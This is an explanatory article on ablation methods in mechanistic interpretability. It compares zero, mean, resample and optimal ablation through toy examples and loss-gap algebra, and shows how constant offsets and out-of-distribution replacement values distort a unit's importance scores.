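# Mean, resample and optimal ablation: does a network unit carry information or only a constant?

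## Why can removing an uninformative unit damage the output?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from the weights and intermediate values, how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. Networks have many parts, so researchers usually begin by asking which of them matter for the behaviour they are studying. The standard method is ablation, in which a researcher replaces the output of one part with some other value, runs the rest of the computation, and measures how much worse the result is. A *unit* here is any part whose output a researcher can replace in this way: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block, or a learned feature (a direction in the network's internal values found by a separate method).

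Replacing a unit's output with zero can make the unit appear to be one of the most important in the network, even if its output never changes and therefore carries no information about the input. Zero looks like the natural replacement because it seems to amount to removing the unit.

### The residual stream and the loss gap

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (roughly, pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It starts as a representation of the token and its position. An attention layer adds its output, then an MLP layer (a small two-layer network) adds its own, and this repeats until a final linear map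 turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. An attention layer's output is the sum of the outputs of several heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use for much of their testing, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 MLP neurons.

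The units' outputs are added together, so it is easy to remove one of them from the sum. But every later layer receives the whole sum as its input, so removing one output changes the input to all of those layers.

To put a number on the damage, write A(x) for the unit's output on input x, M(x) for the model's output, and M(x; a) for the model's output on x when the value a stands in for A(x). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the loss gap as

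Δ = E[ L(M(x; a), M(x)) ] − E[ L(M(x), M(x)) ],

where E is the average over inputs and L is a loss, that is, some measure of how far apart two outputs are. The yardstick is the full model's own output. (Many studies use the correct answers instead.) With squared loss the second term is zero, since it compares the model with itself, and Δ is just the average squared distance by which the ablation moves the output. Everything else stays fixed, in the sense that the weights and the input are the same as before; later layers do recompute their own outputs from the altered sum.

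### A unit that always outputs 10

Any unit's output splits into two pieces:

A(x) = μ + δ(x).

Here μ is the baseline offset, the unit's average output over the inputs under study, and δ(x) is the input-dependent part, what remains after subtracting μ. The average of δ(x) over those inputs is therefore zero. If δ(x) is zero for every x, the unit always outputs μ, so its output carries no information about x.

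Suppose a unit always outputs 10, and the model adds that 10 directly to its final output. Setting the unit to zero shifts every output by 10, so with squared loss Δ = 10² = 100. Suppose a second unit, also added directly to the output, is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Zeroing it gives Δ = 1. Zero ablation therefore scores the constant unit 100 times higher, even though only the second unit distinguishes between inputs.

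The general formula for a directly added unit makes plain where the 100 comes from:

Δ = E[(μ + δ(x))²] = μ² + E[δ(x)²].

The cross term 2μE[δ(x)] drops out because δ averages to zero, so the score is the squared offset plus the variance of the input-dependent part. You can't tell from the score alone which of the two is large. For example, a unit that alternates between 9 and 11 scores 101, of which 100 comes from the offset.

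### Later layers grew up around the offset

Most units in a real network affect the output only through later layers, where removing a unit can cause more complicated damage than a constant shift.

Suppose a later neuron receives 10 from the constant unit and s(x) = ±1 from another unit, subtracts 9 from their sum, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron outputs 2 when s = +1 and 0 when s = −1. Zeroing the constant unit changes this result to −8 or −10, so the neuron outputs 0 in both cases. Its output no longer distinguishes the two kinds of input, even though the unit that carries s still works normally. If the two kinds are equally common and this neuron's output is the model's output, the loss gap is 2. Zeroing the informative unit instead makes the neuron always output 1, for a loss gap of only 1.

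Removing the 10 caused the damage because training had set the neuron's threshold at 9 with the 10 in place. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so later weights come to suit the sums that reach them, including any offsets. Removing an offset gives those weights sums that never occurred in training. Normalisation adds to the problem. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer takes it in, so if a large fixed vector accounts for much of the stream's size, removing that vector changes the scale of everything else in the stream.

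This argument against zero ablation has a fairly definite source in the interpretability literature, the ablation entry in Nanda's glossary. Nanda gives zero as the standard replacement value but calls it "arguably unprincipled", because the model may be using the unit as a bias term, a fixed number added whatever the input. His example is an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Setting it to zero may break the model on all tasks. If the model added that activation directly to its output, as with the always-10 unit, its zero-ablation score under squared loss would be at least 10,000, of which the input-dependent part could account for at most 1.

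In practice, the problem in the example is that removing the unit damages performance on all tasks. Researchers normally ablate units to find the ones responsible for a particular skill, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received the gift. A unit whose removal damages every task damages that skill too, so it ranks near the top of the list even though it has no special connection to the skill.

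Nanda's activation does vary a little, and later layers could subtract 101 and use what is left, so the huge score is not evidence that the unit is useless either. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) retells the argument with a clearer example, a head that adds 100 every time and whose output need not depend on the input at all. Bhargav and Gu cite the argument as their reason for using the mean rather than zero on the middle layer of their own small transformer, but their reference number leads to a different paper, which Nanda co-wrote.

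The standard design of an attention head makes at least part of its output constant. A head takes a weighted average over earlier positions of a "value" vector, which it computes as a linear map of the stream plus a bias b, and then applies an output matrix W. Because the attention weights sum to one, the bias passes through the average unchanged, and the head adds the fixed vector bW at every position of every text, wherever it attends. Some models also begin every text with the same special token, which Nanda describes as a resting position for heads, where a head is effectively off. In a GPT-style model, information only moves forward, so the stream at the first position depends only on that token. A head that rests there therefore adds the same vector each time, which may be small but need not be zero.

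The bias case also shows that a head's zero-ablation score is partly arbitrary, because it can rise or fall without any change in the network's outputs. Before analysing their heads, Bhargav and Gu "folded" the value biases, a routine step that moves bW out of the individual head and into a bias shared by the whole layer. The network still computes exactly the same function, but zeroing the head removes bW only if the biases haven't been folded.

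### Information contained and information used

A unit with a high importance score is a false positive if later computation uses little or no input-dependent information from it. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the damage from losing information about the input, and *spoofing* is the damage from a replacement value that misleads later computation. The always-10 unit is a false positive because it carries no information about the input, so all 100 points of its score come from spoofing.

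The definition covers only the information that later computation *uses*, not all the information a unit contains. A unit contains information about a property of the input if an observer could decode that property from the unit's output, for instance by training a small classifier on it. Later parts of the network may not depend on that property, however. A later layer projects the stream onto particular directions, and any component orthogonal to all of them has no effect on that layer.

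A head could write two numbers, a constant 10 and a signal s(x), while every later layer reads only the 10. An observer could recover s(x) perfectly from the head's output, yet replacing s(x) with any other value would not change the model's output. Zeroing the whole head still does damage because it removes the 10. This head is also a false positive, even though its output is informative to an observer. A classifier that decoded s(x) perfectly would only make it easier to conclude, wrongly, that the model uses s(x).

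Ablation can test only whether later layers use the information in a unit. It changes what those layers receive and measures the effect on the output, so information they don't use has no effect on Δ. Later layers can use information about the input from a unit only if the unit contains it, but they may use none of it even when the unit contains a lot.

The score of 100 is correct, since the model would be wrong by 10 every time without the unit's constant 10. The mistake is to read that score as a measure of information. One participant in the discussion thread *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation to resample ablation?* argues that the right ablation depends on the question, and that zero ablation is correct for someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. That seems right, because anyone rebuilding the model would have to supply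 the 10 somehow.

### Fixing a variable at 0 and then at 1

A test that separates the two cases existed well before anyone applied ablation to language models. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) bred simulated agents ("animats") to get through a maze of walls, each with a single door. An animat's controller has 12 binary variables: six sensors, two motors and four internal bits. These are connected by logic gates, each with a table that gives the probability of every possible output for each combination of inputs.

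To find out what a variable did, Edlund and colleagues forced the gates to read it as always 0, then as always 1, and checked the animat's fitness each time. They noticed that some controllers hold a variable at a fixed value so that a gate always uses certain rows of its table. If that value is 1, forcing the gates to read 1 changes nothing, but forcing them to read 0 makes them use rows they normally never use, and fitness drops. A variable therefore serves as a constant if only one of the two knockouts lowers fitness, and stores or processes information if both do.

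The most successful controller has an internal bit of the second kind, bit 9. A beacon inside each doorway signals whether the next door is to the right, but the signal disappears once the animat leaves the doorway, so the controller has to store it. Bit 9 goes to 0 if the beacon was on and to 1 if not, and it keeps that value until the next wall, where it determines whether the animat turns right or left. A bit fixed at either value could not store this signal. The other three internal bits were connected to the rest of the network, but knocking them out had no effect on fitness.

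(Damage from both knockouts isn't quite proof of information, strictly speaking. The gates are probabilistic, and a bit that flips at random, if random flips happened to help the animat out of dead ends, would fail both knockouts as well.)

Zero ablation is only half of this test, the always-0 knockout, which can't distinguish a constant 1 from a working memory. A binary variable has only two constants, so it's easy to try both. A neuron or a head can take a continuous range of values, and zero may be far from any value it ever produces. The same logic still applies. If some constant leaves the model's outputs intact on a set of inputs, later computation can do without δ(x) on those inputs. Damage from one constant doesn't show that later computation needs δ(x), because another constant might leave the outputs intact.

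Of the four main choices of replacement value, all except zero depend on a reference distribution, which is the set of inputs the researcher uses to compute or draw the replacement.

- *Zero ablation* replaces the unit's output with zero, which removes both μ and δ(x).
- *Mean ablation* replaces it with the unit's average output over the reference distribution.
- *Resample ablation* replaces it with the unit's output on another input, drawn independently from the reference distribution.
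- *Optimal ablation* replaces it with whichever constant gives the lowest expected loss over the reference distribution.

Resample ablation has several names. Nanda calls it "random ablation". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching, alongside "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing".

Li and Janson call all four methods total ablations, meaning that the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input and so carries no information about it. For the unit that always outputs 10, only zero ablation changes the value.

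## What does mean ablation remove?

Mean ablation keeps a unit's baseline offset μ and removes only δ(x). A strictly constant unit has no δ(x) to lose. Its output is μ on every input, so M(x; μ) is the same computation as M(x), and

Δ_mean = E[ L(M(x), M(x)) ] − E[ L(M(x), M(x)) ] = 0.

This argument holds for any loss and any later layers. For example, the neuron with its threshold at 9 still receives 10 and still outputs 2 or 0 depending on s(x). However, the unit must be constant across both the inputs used to compute the mean and those used to compute the loss.

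The reverse doesn't hold. A unit can score zero even if its output varies a great deal, as long as later layers don't use that variation. This isn't a problem for someone looking for false positives.

### Deleting a unit and correcting the bias

People who prune networks (delete units to make a network smaller and faster) have used the same idea for years. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) starts with a constant unit, which you can delete without changing the network's output if you add its contribution to the next layer's bias. For a unit that varies, it proposes adding the contribution of the unit's mean. It calls the resulting change in loss the Mean Replacement Penalty, which should usually be smaller than the penalty for deleting the unit without adjusting the bias.

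*Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) writes out the algebra of mean ablation for neurons in an MLP layer. The second half of the layer computes y = W₂h + b₂ from the neurons' values h. If some neurons are fixed at their means, they contribute the constant vector W₂m, where m holds those means and has zeros everywhere else. You can therefore delete these neurons and use b₂ + W₂m as the new bias. Zero ablation deletes the same neurons but keeps the old bias b₂, so for MLP neurons the two tests differ only in the bias.

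Mean ablation also removes the arbitrariness in attention heads' scores, because the score is the same whether or not a researcher folds the value biases into the layer's shared bias. Folding lowers the head's mean by bW and raises the shared bias by bW, so their sum doesn't change.

The correction matters more when a researcher ablates many units at once, because the missing offsets add up. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes an attempt to reduce models to the components that a single task needs. Under mean ablation, a discarded component still contributes its average output over the reference distribution, so removing it is less likely to push later components outside their normal range. With zero ablation, the final submodel needed more components to keep performing well. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and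 Nadeau (2023) looked for connections whose removal would make GPT-2 small write less toxic text. They cut 12 connections with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation for a similar effect. This fits the idea that mean ablation removes less per cut, but they also weighted the training objective differently in the two runs, so the comparison isn't clean.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but it acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and repeats those experiments with mean ablation as a check.

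### When the output is linear in the unit

If a unit affects the output linearly, the difference between the two scores is exactly the offset's contribution. Suppose

M(x) = W·A(x) + b(x),

where A(x) is now a vector, W is a fixed matrix, and b(x) is everything that the rest of the network adds. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of A(x), that is, E[δ(x)δ(x)ᵀ]. Replacing A(x) with a constant a changes the output by W(a − A(x)). The term b(x) cancels, even if it is strongly correlated with A(x). With squared loss and A(x) = μ + δ(x),

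Δ(a) = E‖W(μ − a) + Wδ(x)‖² = ‖W(μ − a)‖² + E‖Wδ(x)‖².

The cross term is 2(μ − a)ᵀWᵀW·E[δ(x)], which is zero because δ averages to zero. The remaining average, E‖Wδ(x)‖², adds up the variances of the entries of Wδ(x), and those variances are the diagonal entries of WΣWᵀ. Their sum is the trace, written tr. Putting in a = 0 and then a = μ gives

Δ_zero = ‖Wμ‖² + tr(WΣWᵀ)

Δ_mean = tr(WΣWᵀ).

So Δ(a) is exactly the sum of a variation term and an offset term, ‖W(μ − a)‖². Mean ablation sets a = μ, which makes the offset term zero. Since that term can't be negative, no other constant gives a smaller Δ(a) here.

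The unit that outputs 9 or 11 with equal chance, and whose value is added directly to the output, scored 101 under zero ablation. Mean ablation fixes the unit at its mean of 10, so the output is off by 1 every time and the score is 1, which is the unit's variance.

Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation can reverse the ranking of two units. A unit that outputs +3 or −3 with equal chance has no offset, so it scores 9 under both tests. It ranks below the 9-or-11 unit under zero ablation (9 against 101) but above it under mean ablation (9 against 1). Mean ablation gives the right ranking if the question is how much the output depends on each unit's variation across inputs.

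The matrix W matters as much as Σ. In the earlier example, a head writes a constant 10 and a signal s(x), and every later layer reads only the 10. In the linear version, W multiplies the 10 by one and s(x) by zero, so ‖Wμ‖² is 100 and tr(WΣWᵀ) is 0. Mean ablation therefore avoids this false positive too, however widely s(x) varies, whereas a ranking by the raw variance of the head's output would not.

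The exact split also requires measuring loss against the full model's own output. Suppose a unit adds pure noise of +1 or −1 to the output of an otherwise perfect model. Measured against the correct answers, the full model's loss is 1 and the mean-ablated model's loss is 0, so the loss gap is −1. Measured against the full model's own outputs, the gap is +1. Both numbers are right, but the first measures whether the unit helps, while the second measures whether the output depends on it.

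*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), another pruning paper, gives the general term behind this discrepancy, which depends on g(x), the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output on input x. If g(x) is zero on every input and the loss has the same curvature on all of them, the mean is the best constant and the mean-replacement score ranks units by their variance. If g(x) is zero only on average, the mean is still the best constant, but the score gains an extra term, −E[g(x)A(x)]. For the noise unit, g(x) = 2A(x), so the extra term is −2 and the score is 1 − 2 = −1, the correct value. When the loss measures distance from the full model's own output, M(x), g(x) is zero on every input because the full model's output already matches the target exactly.

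### Nonlinear layers and the covariance term

Most units act through later layers that aren't linear. For small changes, though, you can still approximate those layers by their slope. Let F(x) be a single number that the model outputs, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and let Γ(x) be the slope of F with respect to the unit's output on input x. Moving that output from A(x) to a changes F by roughly (a − A(x))Γ(x). Averaged over inputs,

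zero ablation: −E[A(x)Γ(x)] = −μ·E[Γ(x)] − cov(A(x), Γ(x))

mean ablation: E[(μ − A(x))Γ(x)] = −cov(A(x), Γ(x)).

The zero-ablation effect is minus the sum of two terms. The first is the offset (the unit's mean output) times the model's average sensitivity to the unit. The second is a covariance, which measures whether the model is more sensitive to the unit on inputs where the unit's output is high. Mean ablation removes the first term and keeps the second.

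Guo, Li and Chen (2026) state this split for learned features in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of thousands of features, few of them active at once. Researchers often select features whose activity correlates with some behaviour and ablate them, expecting the behaviour to change. Guo and colleagues prove that the correlation does not in general determine the ablation's effect, and their explanation of the mismatch includes the covariance term.

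They estimated both terms in four models, on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. Under zero ablation, the covariance term was larger than the product of means in 52% of feature–task pairs for GPT-2, 34% for Gemma-2-2B, 39% for Gemma-2-9B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B (the Llama figure comes from only 23 pairs). They attribute this to the features firing rarely. For an ablation at a single position, the ratio of the covariance term to the product of means is the correlation between A and Γ, multiplied by the ratio of standard deviation to mean for each of them. A feature that is 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation about ten times its mean, so even a modest correlation can make the covariance term larger than the product of means. The offset should also matter less for such a feature, since its usual value is zero.

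Guo and colleagues tested whether the covariance term helps predict the effect of ablation. They zero-ablated single features and compared the actual change on each prompt with two predictions. One used the average slope over similar prompts, which on average captures only the product of means. The other used the prompt's own slope, which also brings in the covariance. The second prediction had a lower average error in all four models. Measured in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, the error fell from 0.054 to 0.026 in GPT-2, but only from 0.091 to 0.082 in Gemma-2-9B. For most individual features in the two Gemma models, however, the covariance term could not be distinguished from zero.

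The covariance term is the same for every fixed replacement value r, because subtracting A(x) from any constant gives the same covariance with Γ(x). The other term, the product of means (r − E[A(x)])·E[Γ(x)], does depend on r. Unless the average slope E[Γ(x)] is zero, this term vanishes only if r is the mean of A(x) over the same inputs and at the same token position as the expectations. Guo and colleagues take their expectations within small groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length, but they set the feature to its average over the whole task. Their mean ablation therefore doesn't completely remove the product-of-means term. In their estimates, that term is still at least as large as the covariance in 48 to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, though some of this must be sampling noise because a group can have as few as three prompts. Their algebra is correct, but their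 mean-ablation figures are not pure covariances.

This effect has a sign, unlike the squared loss gap, so positive and negative changes can cancel in the average. When the 9-or-11 unit adds directly to the output, the slope is 1 on every input, so the covariance is zero. Mean ablation raises the output by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, so the average change is zero. The loss gap is still 1, because squared errors don't cancel. "Only the covariance remains" therefore describes the average signed change in an output, and the covariance can be zero even when the model uses the unit.

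The same slope approximation for the squared loss gap gives E[δ(x)²Γ(x)²] under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it gives

μ²·E[Γ(x)²] + E[δ(x)²Γ(x)²] + 2μ·E[δ(x)Γ(x)²].

In the linear case Γ was constant, so the last term vanished. Here the term is nonzero whenever the model's squared sensitivity goes up or down with δ(x), and it can have either sign. Offset and variation therefore no longer separate, even where the approximation still holds.

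The slope-based prediction does become inaccurate for large changes. Guo and colleagues give a toy example where a unit outputs 0 or 2 and the model outputs a quarter of its square, which is 0 or 1. The product of means and the covariance each contribute −½, so the predicted average change under zero ablation is −1. The actual change is 0 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, an average of −½. Slopes did better in the trained models, where the prediction from the prompt's own slope had the right sign in 91 to 97% of the single-feature ablations that changed the output.

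### A unit whose sign nobody needs

Squaring also gives a simple example of a false positive from mean ablation. Suppose a unit outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next step squares that value, so the model's output is always 1. An observer could tell from the unit's sign which half an input belongs to, but squaring discards the sign. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0 and changes the model's output from 1 to 0, even though later computation uses no input-dependent information from the unit.

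The unit's mean is 0, so mean ablation feeds the squaring step a 0, which it never receives in normal operation. The output drops from 1 to 0 on every input, and with squared loss, Δ_mean = 1. Zero ablation gives the same score because it also sets the unit to 0. Setting the unit to the constant +1 would have left every output intact, so the whole score comes from what Li and Janson call spoofing.

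A unit that adds +1 or −1 directly to the output also scores 1 under mean ablation, and that score is correct because the output depends on the sign. Neither the score nor the covariance can distinguish this unit from the one whose output is squared. The slope of the square is 2A(x), which rises with the unit's output, so the covariance is 2 and the product of means is 0. The slope approximation therefore assigns the entire effect to the covariance, the term that mean ablation is supposed to keep.

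The usual case for the mean treats it as a guess. If later computation had no access to the unit's actual value, Li and colleagues reason, the mean would be "the most general estimate" of it. There is something to this, because no other constant has a smaller average squared distance from the unit's output. But for the +1/−1 unit, the best guess by that measure is 0, which is wrong on every input. Later layers don't treat the replacement as a guess with some uncertainty around it. They apply the same function to it as to any other value. (Li and colleagues do mention, among the limitations of their method, that the mean may fall outside the normal range and that random samples may be preferable.)

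The general point is that the average activation need not produce the average behaviour. If f stands for the later computation, mean ablation outputs f(E[A(x)]), while the model's average output is E[f(A(x))]. The two are equal for any unit if f is linear. If f squares its input, they differ by

E[A(x)²] − (E[A(x)])² = Var(A(x)),

which for the +1/−1 unit is 1, the whole of the output.

How much this matters depends on how much f bends over the range of the unit's values. If the 9-or-11 unit feeds the same squaring step, the output is 81 or 121, with an average of 101. Mean ablation gives 10² = 100. The errors are 19 and 21, and their squares average to a loss gap of 401. Any constant would leave a gap of at least 400, because the output varies by 20 on either side of its average. Spoofing accounts for the remaining 1. It matters more for the +1/−1 unit because that unit's values lie on opposite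 sides of a bend, with the mean in the middle.

Something similar happens to any unit that writes a vector. The average squared length of its output is ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ), and replacing the output with μ reduces this by tr(Σ). If a head writes vectors of equal length in many different directions, its mean can be close to zero. Replacing its output with that mean can then change the scale of everything else in the residual stream because of normalisation, much as removing a large offset does. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* also warns that the mean may be a poor choice for tanh units. Tanh levels off at −1 and +1, so a unit that is usually near one extreme or the other has a mean that it seldom outputs.

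A unit's average isn't automatically a neutral value to fix it at. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, fixed units of trained image classifiers at constant values and measured the loss of accuracy. Fixing a unit at its average over the training or test images did more damage than fixing it at zero, so they used zero for all their experiments. They measured accuracy on the correct labels, often with many units fixed at once, so the result doesn't establish which test gives the better score for a single unit.

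A likely reason is that these networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose such a unit detects a feature that appears in one image in ten, outputting 10 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The next step outputs 1 if it receives more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Zero ablation makes the model wrong on the one image in ten that has the feature, for a loss gap of 0.1. Mean ablation replaces the unit's output with 1, a value the unit never produces. Since 1 is over the threshold, the next step outputs 1 for every image, and the loss gap is 0.9. Resample ablation would put in a 0 nine times out of ten and a 10 the rest of the time.

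## What does resample ablation test?

Resample ablation gives later layers a value that the unit does produce, but on the wrong input. You draw an input x′ from the reference distribution, independently of x, run the model on it, and record the unit's output A(x′). Then you run the model on x with A(x′) in place of A(x) and measure how far the output moves. The score is the average over many such pairs:

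Δ_resample = E[ L(M(x; A(x′)), M(x)) ] − E[ L(M(x), M(x)) ].

In a language model, the swap covers every token position, so x′ must be adjusted if its length differs from that of x. Li and Janson use only the first tokens of x′ if it is longer than x, and pad it on the left if it is shorter.

The replacement value changes with each draw. Over many draws, later layers receive the same distribution of values from the unit as usual, but those values no longer depend on the current input. A unit that always outputs μ gives the same value on x′ as on x, so the swap changes nothing and the score is 0.

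Conmy and colleagues tested whether three search algorithms could find the connections a task needs in Tracr models, which are tiny transformers whose weights a compiler sets to carry out a known program. They defined the right answer with zero ablation but ran the algorithms with resample ablation. As *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* points out, some of the information the task needs is the same in every input. Resampling preserves this information but zero ablation destroys it, so the right answer included connections that resampling could never flag. When the right answer was also defined with resampling, all three algorithms found it perfectly, although two of them also switched from ablating whole units to ablating connections.

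### Twice the mean-ablation gap

In the linear model with squared loss, fixing the unit at a constant a costs Δ(a) = ‖W(μ − a)‖² + tr(WΣWᵀ). Each draw of x′ fixes the unit at a = A(x′), so the resample score is the average of Δ(a) over the unit's own values. The second term is the same for every draw. In the first, μ − A(x′) is −δ(x′), and the average of ‖Wδ(x′)‖² is tr(WΣWᵀ) again. So

Δ_resample = 2·tr(WΣWᵀ) = 2·Δ_mean.

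Half of the score comes from losing the right value, and half from the variance of its replacement. With the 9-or-11 unit, half the draws supply the right value, for a squared error of 0, and the other half are off by 2, for a squared error of 4. The average squared error is 2, compared with 1 under mean ablation.

Statisticians know this factor of two from permutation importance, which scores a predictor by shuffling its values among the data points. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that in an additive model, the importance is twice the variance of the predictor's contribution, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves the version for linear regression. Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking, so in a linear model the choice between mean and resample ablation hardly matters, as long as you don't compare one unit's mean-ablation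 score with another's resample-ablation score.

Outside linear models, the ratio of the scores can be anything, but resampling still changes the unit itself more than mean ablation does. The average squared distance between A(x′) and A(x) is always twice that between μ and A(x), so the typical change is about √2 times as large. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) gives this as the reason resampling reduced accuracy more than mean ablation in an image classifier. Seven of the classifier's 12 blocks lost significantly more accuracy under resampling and none lost less, though the two tests ranked the blocks almost identically.

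They also shuffled the channels of the mean-ablation change before applying it, so that it had the same size but no longer matched what the block had computed. Averaged over the 12 blocks, this did nearly the same damage. So in that model, the extra damage from resampling is poor evidence that the blocks carry more information than mean ablation showed.

### When the unit passes through a nonlinear step

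The 2013 result holds for any additive model, linear or not. If M(x) = f(A(x)) + b(x) for some function f, then under squared loss

Δ_resample = E[(f(A(x′)) − f(A(x)))²] = 2·Var(f(A))

Δ_mean = Var(f(A)) + (f(μ) − E[f(A)])².

The last term is the squared difference between the output at the average value and the average output. Mean ablation gives the higher score whenever that term is larger than Var(f(A)).

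The +1/−1 unit that feeds a squaring step, which scored 1 under mean ablation, is an example. Its contribution f(A) is always 1, so the variance and the resample score are both 0.

The feature detector that outputs 10 on one image in ten is a less extreme case. Its contribution to the output has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so its score is 0.18 under resampling, against 0.9 under mean ablation. With resampling, the model goes wrong only when exactly one of x and x′ has the feature. The order reverses when the 9-or-11 unit feeds a squaring step. The score is then 800 under resampling and 401 under mean ablation, because the output at the mean is very close to the average output.

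In additive models, resample ablation therefore gives no false positives of this kind. The score is zero exactly when the unit contributes the same amount on every input. This guarantee fails when later layers combine the unit's value with values from other units, as they nearly always do in a transformer.

### Deletion and two kinds of spoofing

Li and Janson divide spoofing, the damage from a misleading replacement value, into two kinds. The replacement may make the model treat the input x as though it were another input x′. Or it may contradict the remaining units' information about x, so that the model treats x in a way it never treated any training input. Every total ablation deletes all of the unit's information about x, so if two total ablations give the same unit different scores, the difference must come from spoofing.

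The paper's example of the first kind is a classifier that depends entirely on one unit to distinguish two inputs, x and x′. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) for x and (0, 1) for x′. The loss is the KL divergence, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the ablated model gives to the full model's answer. Without the unit's information, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), for a loss of log 2, about 0.69. (The paper prints "log 0.5", which is negative, but a KL divergence can't be negative.) If A(x′) is put into the run on x instead, the model gives probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

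When the two inputs are equally common, an independent draw picks the wrong one half the time, so the resample score is infinite too. Under squared loss, the same classifier scores 1, twice the 0.5 for the hedged answer. This factor of two is specific to squared loss, since logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes far more. Even if the classifier assigns only 99% probability to its preferred label, resampling scores about 2.25 on average and hedging about 0.64, a ratio of 3.5.

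For the second kind, suppose that units A and B both carry the same signal s = ±1, and that the model outputs B + (A − B)². Normally A equals B, so the output is s. Resampling A makes it differ from B half the time. When it does, the squared term adds 4 and the model outputs 5 or 3, which it never does normally. The squared change in output is therefore 16 half the time and 0 otherwise, for a score of 8. Mean ablation sets A to 0, which adds only 1 to the output, so it scores 1. Both tests remove everything that A carries about the input, so at least 7 of the 8 points are spoofing.

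Both values that resampling puts into A are normal for A, but their combination with B never occurs in normal operation. Li and Janson expect this to be common because one neuron's value is usually almost predictable from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement produces a combination that is new to the network.

### The case for resampling

The best-known argument for resampling comes from work on causal scrubbing, a method for testing an explanation of a network's behaviour. If the explanation is right, certain internal values are interchangeable, so the researcher swaps them at random and checks whether the behaviour persists. Resample ablation of a single unit is the special case where the explanation is that the unit's output doesn't matter.

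In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that saying a unit "doesn't matter" should mean that the model's behaviour may depend on the general distribution of the unit's values, but not on which value goes with which input. Nobody intends the stronger claim that no later part of the network uses the unit's output at all, since that would let you replace the output with an enormous number, which would wreck the model in practice. Resampling tests exactly the weaker claim, because it keeps the distribution and breaks the pairing between values and inputs. A large constant offset survives resampling because it is part of the distribution.

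Their appendix, *Causal scrubbing*, sets out three objections to zero and mean ablation:

- Both can feed the network values that the unit never produces.
- The effect of such a value on measured performance is unpredictable. Suppose a model happens to give larger answers when a certain unit sits at its mean, a value that never came up in training. On data where the model already guesses too high, mean ablation makes an irrelevant unit appear useful. On data where it guesses too low, the same ablation makes the unit appear harmful.
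- Both remove variation that the model may depend on.

The example given for the third objection shows how zero and mean ablation can miss a unit that matters. A model trained with dropout (random zeroing of units during training) normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but uses M3 instead if M2 is zero. M2's mean is zero, so zero and mean ablation both trigger this fallback, and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2 gives the model a wrong value that doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops.

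Li and Janson would read this case differently. They argue that after training with dropout, a zero signals to later layers that the unit is missing, so zero ablation measures deletion accurately. On that view, the damage from resampling M2 is spoofing. Li and Janson want to know how well the model can do without M2, and it can do almost as well. Chan and colleagues want to know whether the model uses M2 in normal operation. It does, so by their standard a score of zero for M2 is a mistake.

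Chan and colleagues acknowledge the extra penalty. Their baseline for a worthless explanation is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs against the correct labels, and they note that a calibrated guess with no information would have a lower loss. They prefer the harsher baseline because they want to explain why the model makes its particular guesses.

When resampling several units at once, we must also choose whether one x′ supplies all the values or each unit gets its own, a choice that mean ablation avoids. Suppose one unit adds s to the output and another adds −s, so they always cancel. With a shared x′ they still cancel and the score is 0, but with separate draws they fail to cancel half the time and the score is 2. The causal scrubbing appendix treats both as reasonable experiments that test slightly different claims, with separate draws testing the more specific one.

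### Pushing the model toward a wrong answer

In the discussion under *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, one reader asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. The reply was that resampling takes no more compute than mean ablation, and that resampling "biases the model toward some particular corrupt output."

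The post gives an example from the language model Pythia 2.8B. Nanda and colleagues had found a circuit in it that identifies which of three sports a famous player plays. Mean ablation gave 33% accuracy, which is chance. Resampling gave 0%, because it pushed the model toward a specific wrong sport.

That 0% can't come from independent draws. If the three sports were equally common, a randomly chosen player would play the right sport a third of the time, and accuracy would be near 33% again. The replacement values must have come from players of a different sport, which makes this counterfactual ablation (a swap with a matched input that differs in the detail under study). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also uses "resample ablation" for a swap with a paired, altered input, so the name causes confusion. Independent resampling still pushes the model toward a particular answer on each draw, but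 that answer is sometimes right.

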